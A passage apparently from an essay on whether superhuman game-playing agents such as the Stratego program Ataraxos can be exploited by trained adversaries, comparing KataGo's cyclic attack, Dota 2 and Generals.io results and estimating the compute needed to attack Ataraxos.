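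These conditions make the match a better test of exploitability than most contests between people and programs. They also resemble those of the Dota 2 Arena, where one team found a method that worked repeatedly. But 20 games against one expert are still a small search for weaknesses. Go players used KataGo for years without discovering the cyclic attack, so Niemeijer's failure to find a weakness doesn't show that a trained adversary would fail too.

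Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learns with penalties that keep its play from changing too fast or becoming too predictable, and these penalties weaken during training. When Sokota and colleagues weakened them too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, then became less random and often easy to exploit. The final program also searches before each move, using its own network to predict what both sides will do. Search raised its rating on a chess-style scale from 2,095 to 2,218 when constrained to stay close to the network's usual choices, but lowered it to 1,733 without that constraint. Sokota and colleagues say the unconstrained search had overfitted to peculiarities of the network that other opponents didn't share.

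Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report similar success in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of ordinary self-play training on four graphics processors, their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings on the public ladder. These results show that fairly simple self-play can produce a superhuman agent outside perfect-information games. Like the Dota 2 results, they don't show how the agent would do against the opponent best able to exploit it.

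A direct attack on Ataraxos looks possible, since its code is public and its training cost less than $8,000. But the attack might take a lot of computation, because Ataraxos spends about 1.26 seconds of processor time searching for each move. If it made 300 moves in a typical game, it would need about 105,000 processor-hours to play a million games, which is roughly how many the cyclic adversary needed. That is 34 times the processor-hours used to train Ataraxos. An attacker could avoid much of this computation by starting with the network alone and adding search later.

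A test in Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side, would take less compute. In this version, the network without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players in the world, by 29–17, 36–12 and 26–21, not counting draws. Researchers could quickly train an adversary against this network, which is already superhuman.
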